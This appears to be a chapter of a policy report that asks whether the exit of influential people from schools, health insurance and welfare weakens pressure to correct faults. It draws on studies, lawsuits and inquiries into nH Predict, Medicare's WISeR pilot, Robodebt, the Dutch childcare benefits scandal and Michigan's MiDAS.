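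Arendt and Holm (2026), in *The Demand for Private Schools and Its Impact on School Segregation*, also found that pupils from high-status families account for the growth of private schooling in Denmark, and that disadvantaged children are more segregated where more pupils attend private schools. They used the opening of new private schools to identify cause and effect. The change in classmates thus seems real in a rich country with generous public schools, but segregation measures are a poor guide to who complains about the schools.

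### Voting in school elections

Few studies measure parental voice directly. The Florida and Chile studies do not, and the researchers who have tried counted votes, probably because election officials keep records, while nobody collects every complaint to a principal or the attendance at parents' meetings. This is a serious gap, because Hirschman thought the best parents exerted their influence through complaints and meetings.

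Ohio elects its school boards in November of odd-numbered years, when most other contests are local. In *Government Privatization and Political Participation*, Cook, Kogan and colleagues (2019) examined 265 districts between 1999 and 2011, while charter schools, which receive public money but run independently of the district, were spreading. When the share of a district's pupils in charter schools rose by one percentage point, people cast 2.5 to 4% fewer votes for the school board. Cook and colleagues found little sign that sitting members became more or less likely to keep their seats, but they could look only at elections held a few months after pupils enrolled.

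In a district of average size, one percentage point is about 40 pupils, and the drop is 100 to 160 votes for each seat. Those pupils have at most about 80 parents, many of whom would not have voted anyway, so the parents who left can't account for the whole drop. Either their neighbours lost interest too or the estimate reflects something else about districts where charter schools grew. Cook and colleagues checked for the second possibility and found that future growth in charter schools did not predict present voting, which is reassuring. However, when they allowed each district its own trend, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

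Voting fell mainly in districts with poor, low-achieving and minority pupils, where the share of voters who were Black or had children also fell slightly. This reduced political pressure from people outside the elite.

In *School Choice and Household Participation in School District Politics*, McIlwain, Reckhow and Gordon (2025) matched Michigan pupils' addresses to the voter register to see whether adults voted in households whose children had left the local schools. They looked at school bond elections, in which residents decide whether to raise property taxes to pay for school buildings. In 2017 and 2019, average turnout was 24% in households whose children attended their own district's schools and 8% in households that used a charter school or another district's school.

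Poverty explains some of that gap. After allowing for income, race and the number of children, turnout was still 15 percentage points lower in households using another district's schools and 12 points lower in those using charter schools. The same kind of comparison gave a gap of only 2 points in the national midterm elections of November 2018. These parents still voted in national elections but were less likely to vote in the election about schools their children didn't attend, as the claim would predict.

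Whether leaving caused this is less clear. In eight districts that held two bond elections close together, McIlwain and colleagues found 145 households that had moved a child out between the elections. The change in their turnout was about 2 points worse than that of households that stayed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps they had never cared much about bond elections, even before they left. A missing voter is also not always a loss to the school, since a parent who has left would pay the higher tax, get nothing for it, and might have voted no.

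The British survey of public services found no such withdrawal among people who had gone private. The two results may be compatible, because a British council does many things besides running schools, while a bond election in Michigan is often only about schools. There is also evidence that charter schools can increase voting a generation later. *Why Does Education Increase Voting?* (Cohodes and Feigenbaum, 2021) used the lotteries that allocate places at Boston's charter schools and found that attending one raised pupils' turnout in their first presidential election as adults by six points, from 35%. These extra voters may make up for some of the parents' votes that a city loses in school elections.

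All these voters used free alternatives, and many were poor. Michigan's pupil records cover only publicly funded schools, so they omit fee-paying families, the closest group in the state to the elite in the claim. Matching private schools' enrolment lists to the same voter register would show whether those families also skip school elections or turn out and vote no.

### Parents who pressed for segregation

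The loss-of-pressure claim assumes that the people who leave would have pressed for something useful to those who stay. Magness describes parents for whom this was false in *School Vouchers and the Inverse-Hirschman Scenario*. In the American South of the late 1950s, after the Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools, some of the most active white parents attended meetings and voted in school board elections to keep Black children out. Their schools spent money on lawyers to fight integration. Magness argues that nearly everyone left behind would have been better off if a public grant had paid for such families to move to all-white private schools.

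At least one segregationist saw the danger. In 1959, when Virginia's legislature was considering tuition grants that white parents could use in this way, John Battle, the lawyer for Charlottesville's schools, spoke against them at a parents' meeting. He wanted white families to stay and fill every desk. Full schools with small class limits and carefully drawn catchment areas could admit a handful of Black pupils, appear to comply with the courts and refuse the rest. Like Hirschman, Battle believed that a cause weakens when its most committed supporters leave, but he used the argument for a vile purpose.

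Magness offers a thought experiment and gives no figures for any school that segregationists left. The argument also assumes that segregationists lose control of the public schools once their children are elsewhere, which did not happen in Prince Edward County, also in Virginia. To avoid integration, the county closed its public schools from 1959 until a Supreme Court decision in 1964. It subsidised a private school for white children and provided no schooling for Black children. Magness sets this case aside because a county with no public schools offers no choice, which is fair as a defence of vouchers. But the case shows that the departure of a hostile group does not always free those who remain.

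A milder version of the problem is common. The Chilean parents who wanted selective schools were also using their influence, and they could get what they wanted only at the expense of other people's children. The same can happen with software. Repairing a calculation doesn't hurt other users, but many automated systems rank people, and one applicant can rise in a ranking only if another falls. If influential applicants stayed in an automated hiring system and complained, an employer might respond by giving more weight to the universities they attended, which would change the system for everyone and make it worse for most.

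### From schools to software

Competition improved Florida's schools because they risked losing pupils and the money that came with them. Among automated decisions, hiring is the closest parallel.

Software that applies a fixed rule has no equivalent of the effect of classmates. Danielle Johnson's two wages would have fallen into one month whoever else was claiming. A trained model could have such an effect, because its makers may retrain it on the records of the people it has judged. If patients who can afford it pay for their own care instead of appealing, an insurer's records will contain refusals that nobody overturned, and a model trained on those records will treat the refusals as correct. The people who stay would then be worse off because of who had left, as pupils might be, although I know of no study that has measured this.

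The largest difference between schools and automated decisions is that schools vary from place to place, while software can be identical everywhere. The United States has about 13,000 school boards, and a demanding parent who gets a better maths teacher appointed in one town does nothing for pupils in the next. If all the active parents leave a town, its schools lose that pressure to improve. A repair to a national benefits system reaches claimants in every town, so far fewer effective complaints are needed, and one determined claimant with a good lawyer can be enough.

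Faults are also easier to see when systems vary. Parents can compare their school with one in the next district, and the research on Florida and Chile depended on some areas having more private schools than others. When one program applies the same rule to everybody, claimants have no better version to point to and researchers have no comparison group. Systems that differ between American states, such as those that decide who gets Medicaid, are more promising to study.

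Parents deal with a school for years and can vote for the people who run it, while someone rejected by a résumé filter encounters it once, often without knowing, and has no elected board to vote out. The fall in school voting that the studies measured therefore has no close equivalent in most automated decisions. Influential people who leave those systems would take away their appeals, lawsuits and letters, which the school studies did not count.

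## Records of health care where patients can buy a way out

In health care, patients with money can pay to avoid a waiting list or an insurer's software. Paying to avoid a waiting list can also change how long other patients wait, since it uses surgeons' time.

### Private care beside a public service

Surveys in Britain and Sweden, described earlier, gave no consistent sign that people who use private care turn against the public service. But when they leave, they can still change how long everyone else waits. Suppose a public hospital can do 100 hip operations a month and doctors refer 110 patients, so the waiting list grows by ten a month. If 15 of those patients pay to go private, the list shrinks by five a month. But if private work takes so much of the surgeons' time that the hospital can do only 80 operations, the list grows by 15. Those who stay are better off only if the hospital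 loses fewer operations than patients, whether or not the private patients would have complained.

Concierge medicine, in which a doctor charges an annual retainer for longer appointments and quicker access, takes time from other patients more directly. Suppose a town's five doctors each have 2,000 patients, and one switches to retainers and keeps 400. If the other 1,600 spread evenly across the remaining four doctors, each of those doctors will have 2,400 patients and a sixth less time per patient.

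Patients who pay a retainer to a concierge doctor may still be subject to automated decisions, because many American concierge doctors bill insurers for treatment and those bills go through the same review as everyone else's. The retainer gives these patients a doctor with time to dispute the insurer's decisions. Comparing appeal rates at concierge and ordinary practices would show how often these doctors do so. Patients avoid the insurer's review only if their doctors refuse insurance and they pay for all their care themselves.

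### When healthy people can prove it

Iversen and Rehm (2021), in *The Data Revolution and the Transformation of Social Protection*, predict that people whose data show they are low-risk will leave. Suppose eight people in ten will each cost a health insurer £1,000 a year on average, and the other two £11,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone the average, £3,000. Some of the eight know they are healthy and decline to pay that much. This raises the average cost of those who remain, so the premium goes up and more people leave.

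A government can stop healthy people from leaving shared insurance by making everyone pay. Iversen and Rehm argue that voters accepted compulsory insurance partly because few of them knew their own risks, so sharing the cost suited nearly everyone. People can now learn more about those risks from genetic tests and fitness trackers. If eight people in ten can prove that they are healthy, a private insurer can offer them cover for £1,000, and they can outvote the two who would have to pay £11,000. Privacy laws do little to protect those two, because insurers will assume that anyone who withholds data is a bad risk. Real health costs are roughly this uneven. About half of American health spending in 2009 went to 5% of people, although the healthy majority will eventually grow old and probably need more care.

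To test part of the argument, Iversen and Rehm studied life insurance in 22 rich countries between about 1983 and 2013. They used the years of life people lost to disease before age 70 to estimate how much insurers could know, reasoning that countries with better diagnosis lose fewer. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of information raised life insurance premiums, relative to the size of the economy, by about 4.5 percent in the first year and 8 percent in the long run. The effect was stronger in countries that right-wing parties had often governed.

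They don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and the measure is rough, because countries where fewer people die young probably differ in many ways that affect life insurance sales. The choice of market is a bigger limitation, because governments provide almost no life insurance, so this market could grow without anyone leaving a public service.

If the prediction is right, the people who leave public insurance will be those who claim least. They meet few errors, so their leaving removes few complaints, and the loss to those who stay comes mostly through taxes and votes. Iversen and Rehm also mention why better-off people might keep caring about a public system they don't use. Many middle-class Americans spend all their savings on long-term care for illnesses such as Alzheimer's and then qualify for Medicaid, which they supported while they still had private insurance. People who can afford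 private care for a year or two may need public insurance if an illness lasts ten years.

### How a prediction can end payment for care

Medicare is the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each treatment, while in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers to provide the cover. Both use prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get approval before a treatment. In 2023 Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million of these decisions, almost two for each member, while traditional Medicare made fewer than 400,000, about one for every hundred people. These figures come from Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, by a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

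When an old person breaks a leg and moves from hospital to a rehabilitation centre, the insurer approves the stay first and decides during it when to stop paying. UnitedHealth, the largest Advantage insurer, has used a program called nH Predict, made by its subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. When the insurer stops paying, the patient can go home, appeal or pay the bills.

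Such a prediction describes the typical patient. If it is a median, half of the patients with similar records stayed longer, some for good reasons, such as an infection or a spouse too frail to help at home. Staff can allow for these reasons only if their managers let them. According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to an average over many patients, in which case staff could let one patient stay longer but had to keep others for less time than predicted.

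The best-known legal challenge is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which two families brought in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the complaint alleges that it stopped because of the nH Predict program. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions.

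The Lokkens found the money to pay and still became lead plaintiffs, contrary to what the loss-of-pressure claim would suggest. Paying may have strengthened their case, since a court can order an insurer to refund a year of bills, while it is harder to put a dollar amount on the harm to a patient who went home too early. This advantage probably exists only for large bills, since a family that paid $300 for a scan would have little reason to sue.

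The case survived a major challenge, and in March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). It was still going on in September 2026, nearly three years after it began. Humana, the second-largest Advantage insurer, also used naviHealth and is being sued in a similar class action, so a patient who left UnitedHealth for Humana could have faced the same predictions.

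### Few appeals and many reversals

The Lokken complaint alleges that about 90% of these refusals were reversed when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients did. The 90% figure covers only appealed refusals, so it can't be used as the program's error rate, though people often quote it that way. Out of 10,000 refusals, patients would appeal about 20 and win about 18. The program's error rate would be about 0.2% if all the other refusals were right, and about 90% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

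Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted 3.2 million refusals of prior authorization in 2023, and patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of them. More than 80% of those appeals, over 300,000, succeeded, though some did so only because a doctor sent in a missing document. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million refusals. If a quarter of those were wrong, patients went without 700,000 approvals they should have had.

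These counts don't include income, so they don't show whether richer patients appeal more. Doctors' offices can file appeals for their patients, so a well-staffed office may matter as much as a patient's savings.

Successful appeals seem to have done little to change how insurers decide. The Lokken complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew how often patients won. If so, the company had the information but too little reason to act on it. At the average appeal rate, a Medicare Advantage insurer keeps the savings from about nine refusals in ten. At the rate the complaint alleges for nH Predict, it keeps the savings from about 998 in 1,000. A successful appeal reverses one decision and does not require the insurer to look for similar cases. A class action can go further, because the lawyers can demand internal documents and the court can consider everyone the program affected.

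Major insurers did pledge in June 2025 to cut back on prior authorization. Within days, the government announced that it would bring more of it to traditional Medicare, a coincidence noted by Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*

### Automated review reaches traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization. In 2023 it applied to less than 1% of spending on doctors' services and other outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. The new programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is a useful test because it applies prior authorization to older Americans and their doctors, who have considerable political influence and had mostly been able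 to avoid it.

WISeR covers a short list of procedures that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, thinks doctors overuse, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a doctor can either ask for approval first or treat the patient and face a review before payment. Private technology companies carry out the reviews with help from AI, and a human clinician must check every refusal.

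CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its refusals avert, but nothing for refusals that a doctor or patient later overturns, so a successful appeal costs the company money. Suppose a company earns $100 for every refusal that stands, and refuses 1,000 requests, 300 of them wrongly. If a fifth of the wrongly refused patients win on appeal, the company earns $94,000. CMS also cuts payments for slow or inaccurate decisions, but *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10%. Even after a 10% cut, the company would keep $84,600, compared with $70,000 if it had refused only the 700 requests that deserved refusal. In this example, the company would earn more by refusing correctly only if about three-quarters or more of the wrongly refused patients appealed and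 won.

Early results suggest that WISeR reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country from 2024 to mid-2026. Patients in the six states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other listed procedures, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The drop was largest in the first three months.

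CMS chose states partly for how often doctors there performed these procedures, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. But Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that procedures CMS had planned to include but never did changed little. They fell 2% in the six states and rose 5% elsewhere, a difference that was not significant. Prior authorization is therefore the likelier cause of the drop. The records also include patients who are not on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger. Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

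### The response in Congress and from doctors

Opposition to the WISeR Model began before the programme started. In July 2025, 42 members of the House of Representatives asked CMS to halt it. The American College of Physicians warned about unintended consequences in September, and in November six members introduced a bill to stop it. A House committee also voted to withhold its funding, but the final spending law left that out. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) covers this history and the programme's first months.

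CMS had promised decisions within 72 hours, but after the reviews began, one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two of the six companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. One Ohio practice wrote of patients "crying in pain because their procedures are being delayed". In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

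In Texas, the companies initially approved about 62% of requests, and physician review raised the figure to 84%, reversing about 22 of every 38 refusals. The final rate is still lower than in Medicare Advantage, where approvals often exceed 90%, although a programme aimed at overused procedures ought to refuse more. These are early figures from one state.

Four senators had asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. GAO decided in May 2026 that it should have, which let opponents seek a Senate vote on repeal that supporters couldn't filibuster. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted unanimously to bar federal spending on the programme. One Democrat credited the unanimity to Andy Harris, a Republican member and former physician, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* in Potter's newsletter, HEALTH CARE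 un-covered. In July, however, the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking up the repeal.

The spending bill then stalled, and a temporary law left WISeR running. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that this law expires on 11 December 2026 and that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. The programme may yet end, but complaints from an influential group with allies in both parties had not ended it in its first eleven months.

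Party loyalty accounts for some of this. It is also unclear how much of the pressure came from patients, because doctors lose a fee whenever a contractor refuses a procedure. Their interests match their patients' when a refusal is wrong, but not when the treatment would have done no good. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, notes that CMS picked these procedures because there is evidence that doctors perform many of them unnecessarily. If doctors forced CMS to drop WISeR, some patients would regain care they needed, but others would again get injections they were better off without.

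The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group with no patients, also put pressure on CMS. It sued the agency in March 2026 for its records on WISeR, and the delays and refusal counts above come from what it obtained. Pressure from groups like this weakens the claim that nothing can replace elite complaints, although EFF was publicising problems that doctors had already reported to CMS.

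### What the complaints changed

Complaints worked best on problems that CMS itself considered faults. Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing decision letters and a website that did not work. The New Jersey company, which had 459 cases awaiting a letter, replied that it had dealt with most causes of the backlog. The Arizona company, which had sent no decision letters at all, said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. CMS later made Virtix submit a formal plan for correcting its delays, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). These corrections were systemic because faster decisions help every patient in the state.

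In April CMS also postponed the review of two procedures, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, saying it needed more time to prepare. The delay temporarily spared patients who needed those procedures from review but left the system unchanged for everyone else.

The closest thing to a correction of the decisions themselves came in Ohio, where Innovaccer is the contractor. Its presentation to hospitals, *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), lists "Refined clinical criteria based on provider feedback" among the company's achievements. If the new criteria are more accurate, all later patients in Ohio benefit from the complaints doctors sent in. Innovaccer does not say in the presentation which criteria it changed or whether it now refuses fewer people.

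CMS has kept the payment formula, which critics consider the main fault. From the agency's point of view, the programme is meant to reduce the number of procedures, so a complaint that contractors refuse too much doesn't describe a malfunction. The double-counting of wages in Danielle Johnson's case was different, because the benefits department's own barrister called the result arbitrary. The loss-of-pressure claim assumes that everyone can recognise a fault. When the institution and its critics disagree about whether something is a fault, influential complainers may get a faster system that makes the same decisions.

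CMS would not lose much money by giving way. Most of the programme's likely savings come from skin substitutes, and CMS expects a separate nationwide change in how it pays for them to cut that spending by nearly 90% in 2026. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* concludes that the new prices will probably save far more than the reviews. This suggests that CMS has kept the programme, at least for now, more out of commitment to the policy than to save money.

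### Ways around the review

Patients can still get out of WISeR. Someone with savings can pay for a treatment that Medicare refuses, which is realistic for a steroid injection, but most people could not afford an implanted nerve stimulator. The rules apply to doctors in the six states, so a patient in New Jersey who can travel could presumably get the same injection in New York without review. Moving to an Advantage plan would not help, since those plans have their own prior authorization.

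CMS has also begun to exempt doctors whose requests are usually approved, starting in Washington state. National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) gives the threshold as a 90% approval rate on at least ten requests, but the contractor's own notice, Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026), gives an average of 80%. The exemption lasts a year and presumably spares these doctors' patients much waiting. But when a contractor refuses a doctor whose requests it nearly always approves, that refusal is more likely than usual to be wrong, so the programme is exempting the doctors whose complaints would be most useful for finding its errors.

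Exempting them also distorts the figures. Suppose a contractor approves 84% of all requests, and a quarter of the requests come from doctors with a 96% approval rate. Once those doctors are exempt, the contractor's approval rate falls to 80%, though the contractor treats everyone else as before. The remaining doctors would look worse, and officials could take the lower rate as evidence that the reviews are needed. This is the opposite of the effect in the invented complaint table, where the departure of influential users made bad software look better.

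## Case histories of automated welfare decisions

WISeR covers older Americans and their doctors, who have allies in Congress. Most people subject to automated welfare decisions lack such allies, so these cases show how long a fault can last when few influential people face it. Official inquiries have examined two cases in detail, Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Court rulings and audits cover a third, Michigan's MiDAS system, which accused unemployed people of fraud.

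### Robodebt

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what they earn each fortnight. Claimants report those earnings to Centrelink, the benefits office, while employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker, often as one figure for the year. Officials used to compare the two and look into the worst mismatches, about 20,000 a year. An officer would check the file, contact the claimant and, if that didn't settle it, ask the employer for details.

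Robodebt began with pilots in 2015, went online in September 2016 and removed most of that work. The department wrote to people about a mismatch and told them to explain it on a website. If they didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the fortnightly figure was too high for the benefit the person had received, the department demanded repayment, generally with a 10% penalty. This account comes from the royal commission into the scheme, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

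Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, worked full-time for the first half of the Australian financial year, which starts in July. She then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. To illustrate her pattern with invented figures, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a student can earn $400 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
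|---|---|---|
| Wages she really earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Wages after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | not claiming | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $400) = $200 |
| False overpayment | none | $300 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to $3,900, or $4,290 with the penalty. The student owes nothing, because she had no wages while she was claiming. The software counted wages she earned in months when she did not need help as if she had earned them while claiming.

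Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but very few claimants do. Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed benefit records for the royal commission, found that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had steady incomes, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The share with uneven incomes is the nearest thing to an error rate, although some of these people had also misreported their earnings and did owe money. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026).

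Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, gave the first warning in late 2014, before the scheme existed. They pointed out that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. It was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

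Complaints became hard to miss in late 2016, when the department expanded from a trial on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers ran many stories about people who could prove they owed nothing. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister in December to explain the flaw. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, had also raised it. Ministers replied that nothing had changed and they were recovering taxpayers' money.

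The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, looked into the scheme in early 2017. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. They produced the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it, and gave a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He concluded that the debts were accurate, and ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*, a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

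Two women, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised that Masterton's debt had no legal basis, and the department recalculated it to zero, which ended her case before a judge could rule. The department tried the same with Amato but would not pay interest on the money it had already taken from her, so her case continued, as the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) explains. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt. On 19 November 2019 a minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaging alone. Claimants started a class action the same day, and in June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, with A$475 million for victims. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026)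 puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, well over the expected savings from the whole package.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive a childcare allowance, which is highest for those on the lowest incomes. Software chose many of the people to check, and officials did most of the damage afterwards. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, recommended a clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, effectively because it thought the office paying the benefits had to work like a machine. This account comes from the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

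From about 2013 the tax administration, which paid the allowance, made large-scale use of a risk model trained on correct and incorrect applications. The model picked out suspect applications for officials to check by hand. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory. A separate anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency before anyone had examined their individual cases.

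Officials then applied a rule known as "all or nothing". Suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000 a year, the allowance covers €14,000, and the parents pay €900 of their €1,000 share. Officials could have reclaimed an amount proportional to the unpaid €100, about €93. Under all or nothing they reclaimed the full €14,000, which the childcare provider had already received. A missing signature could have the same result.

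Parents who couldn't repay could ask for a plan based on their income, unless officials decided they had shown malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay in 24 equal instalments, or €583 a month in the example, and officials could seize their car or force the sale of their home. Between 2012 and 2019 officials applied this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later check of a random sample of these labels found 94% unjustified. That figure includes labels for which officials had not properly recorded a reason, so some of those parents may have cheated. The check didn't cover the original decisions to reclaim the money, for which no comparable error rate exists. Social workers also removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

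In 2009 the tax administration asked the State Advocate, the state's own lawyer, about the strict rule. He thought it arguable, but saw room to reclaim only part of the money and wanted officials to judge each case on its merits. The administration chose the strict reading and argued for it in court. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it from 2012 until 2019. Officials could then tell ministers that the law left no alternative.

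Parents wrote to the minister for social affairs in 2013 and 2014. In late 2014 the tax administration proposed reclaiming only the unpaid share, but officials at the social affairs ministry did not want a change, and the proposal went no further. In March 2017 a technical coordinator in the benefits office recommended compensating several hundred families from one childcare agency, where investigators had found no evidence of fraud, but managers declined. The National Ombudsman publicly made the same recommendation that August. When members of parliament asked whether parents had suffered unnecessarily, the responsible minister said there was no evidence of it, an answer he later called idiotic.

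A lawyer, two politicians and some journalists together exposed the case. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, used internal documents to show what officials had done, and a journalist quoted in the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* says that "it all started with Eva". Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt campaigned in parliament, as Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020) describes. Leijten later sat on the inquiry committee, which is a reason to read its stronger language with some caution. Questions from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led the tax administration to re-examine its evidence, and in June 2019 the minister in charge accepted that it was too weak. The Council of State abandoned its earlier rulings in October, and proportionate repayment began on 25 December 2019.

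The finance ministry then overcorrected, compensating at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million system, in October 2013. For nearly two years the software decided on its own that people had committed fraud, in cases going back as far as 2007. The agency then added penalties of up to four times the disputed sum and took money from wages and tax refunds.

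MiDAS often lacked the evidence it needed. Some records had been lost or damaged in the transfer from a 30-year-old mainframe, and the software could not read forms that claimants had faxed, because the agency stored them in another program. MiDAS found Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, guilty of fraud even though he had truthfully reported that he quit his job. The judge who heard his appeal threw out the finding on 29 April 2014 and blamed a glitch in the new system. Other judges said much the same that summer. The agency did not require a person to verify each fraud finding until 7 August 2015. These details come from a Detroit Free Press investigation republished in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

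The 93% figure covers only the cases that MiDAS decided alone, in which it falsely accused about 20,000 people, and not all of the more than 60,000 accusations counted by The Nation. Staff were involved in about 28,000 others, and by May 2017 the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but wrongly accusing nearly one person in two of fraud is still terrible.

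State auditors found in 2016 that the agency had not given adequate notice to those it accused in 2014, so many could not appeal in time. Only 8% of the findings that people did appeal were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

In December 2014 the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman. He protested online within the time limit, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015 (Michigan Supreme Court, 2021). Three weeks later the agency declared its decisions against him "null and void", and it eventually returned his money. The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have prompted the reversal, but the agency had stopped letting MiDAS decide alone a month before he sued, so it might have reviewed his case anyway.

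No single complaint clearly explains why the agency changed course that August. Claimants had been winning appeals for over a year, and a local television station had been reporting on innocent people with enormous fines since about the spring, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The best-connected critic, congressman Sander Levin, did not demand a review of every automated case until December 2016, after the 93% figure came out, as Michigan Public (2016) reported. By then the software had not decided a case alone for 16 months, so Levin's demand can explain at most the checking of old cases. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million to settle Bauserman's class action in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that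 victims could sue for money.

### How long the corrections took

| System | First documented warning | Public exposure | Change to the system | Warning to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014, department's own lawyers | December 2016, newspapers and charities | 19 November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Dutch childcare allowance | 2009, State Advocate | August 2017, Ombudsman | 25 December 2019 | About 10 years |
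| MiDAS | 29 April 2014, appeal judge | About spring 2015, local television | 7 August 2015 | 15 months |

The Dutch row shows ten years partly because the warning there was weaker. Australia's lawyers doubted that averaging was legal, whereas the Dutch State Advocate only preferred a softer rule, and the courts then disagreed with him for years. Counting from public exposure, correction took two years and four months in the Netherlands and nearly three years in Australia.

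### Newer systems

Amsterdam avoided a similar scandal by testing. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating, according to a joint account published in 2025 by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw. An early version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. When they tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the right people to investigate. The city then dropped it. This is direct evidence against the last step of the claim, that nothing else can supply the pressure to fix a system. The case is unusual, though, because Amsterdam's officials had just watched the childcare scandal bring down a national government.

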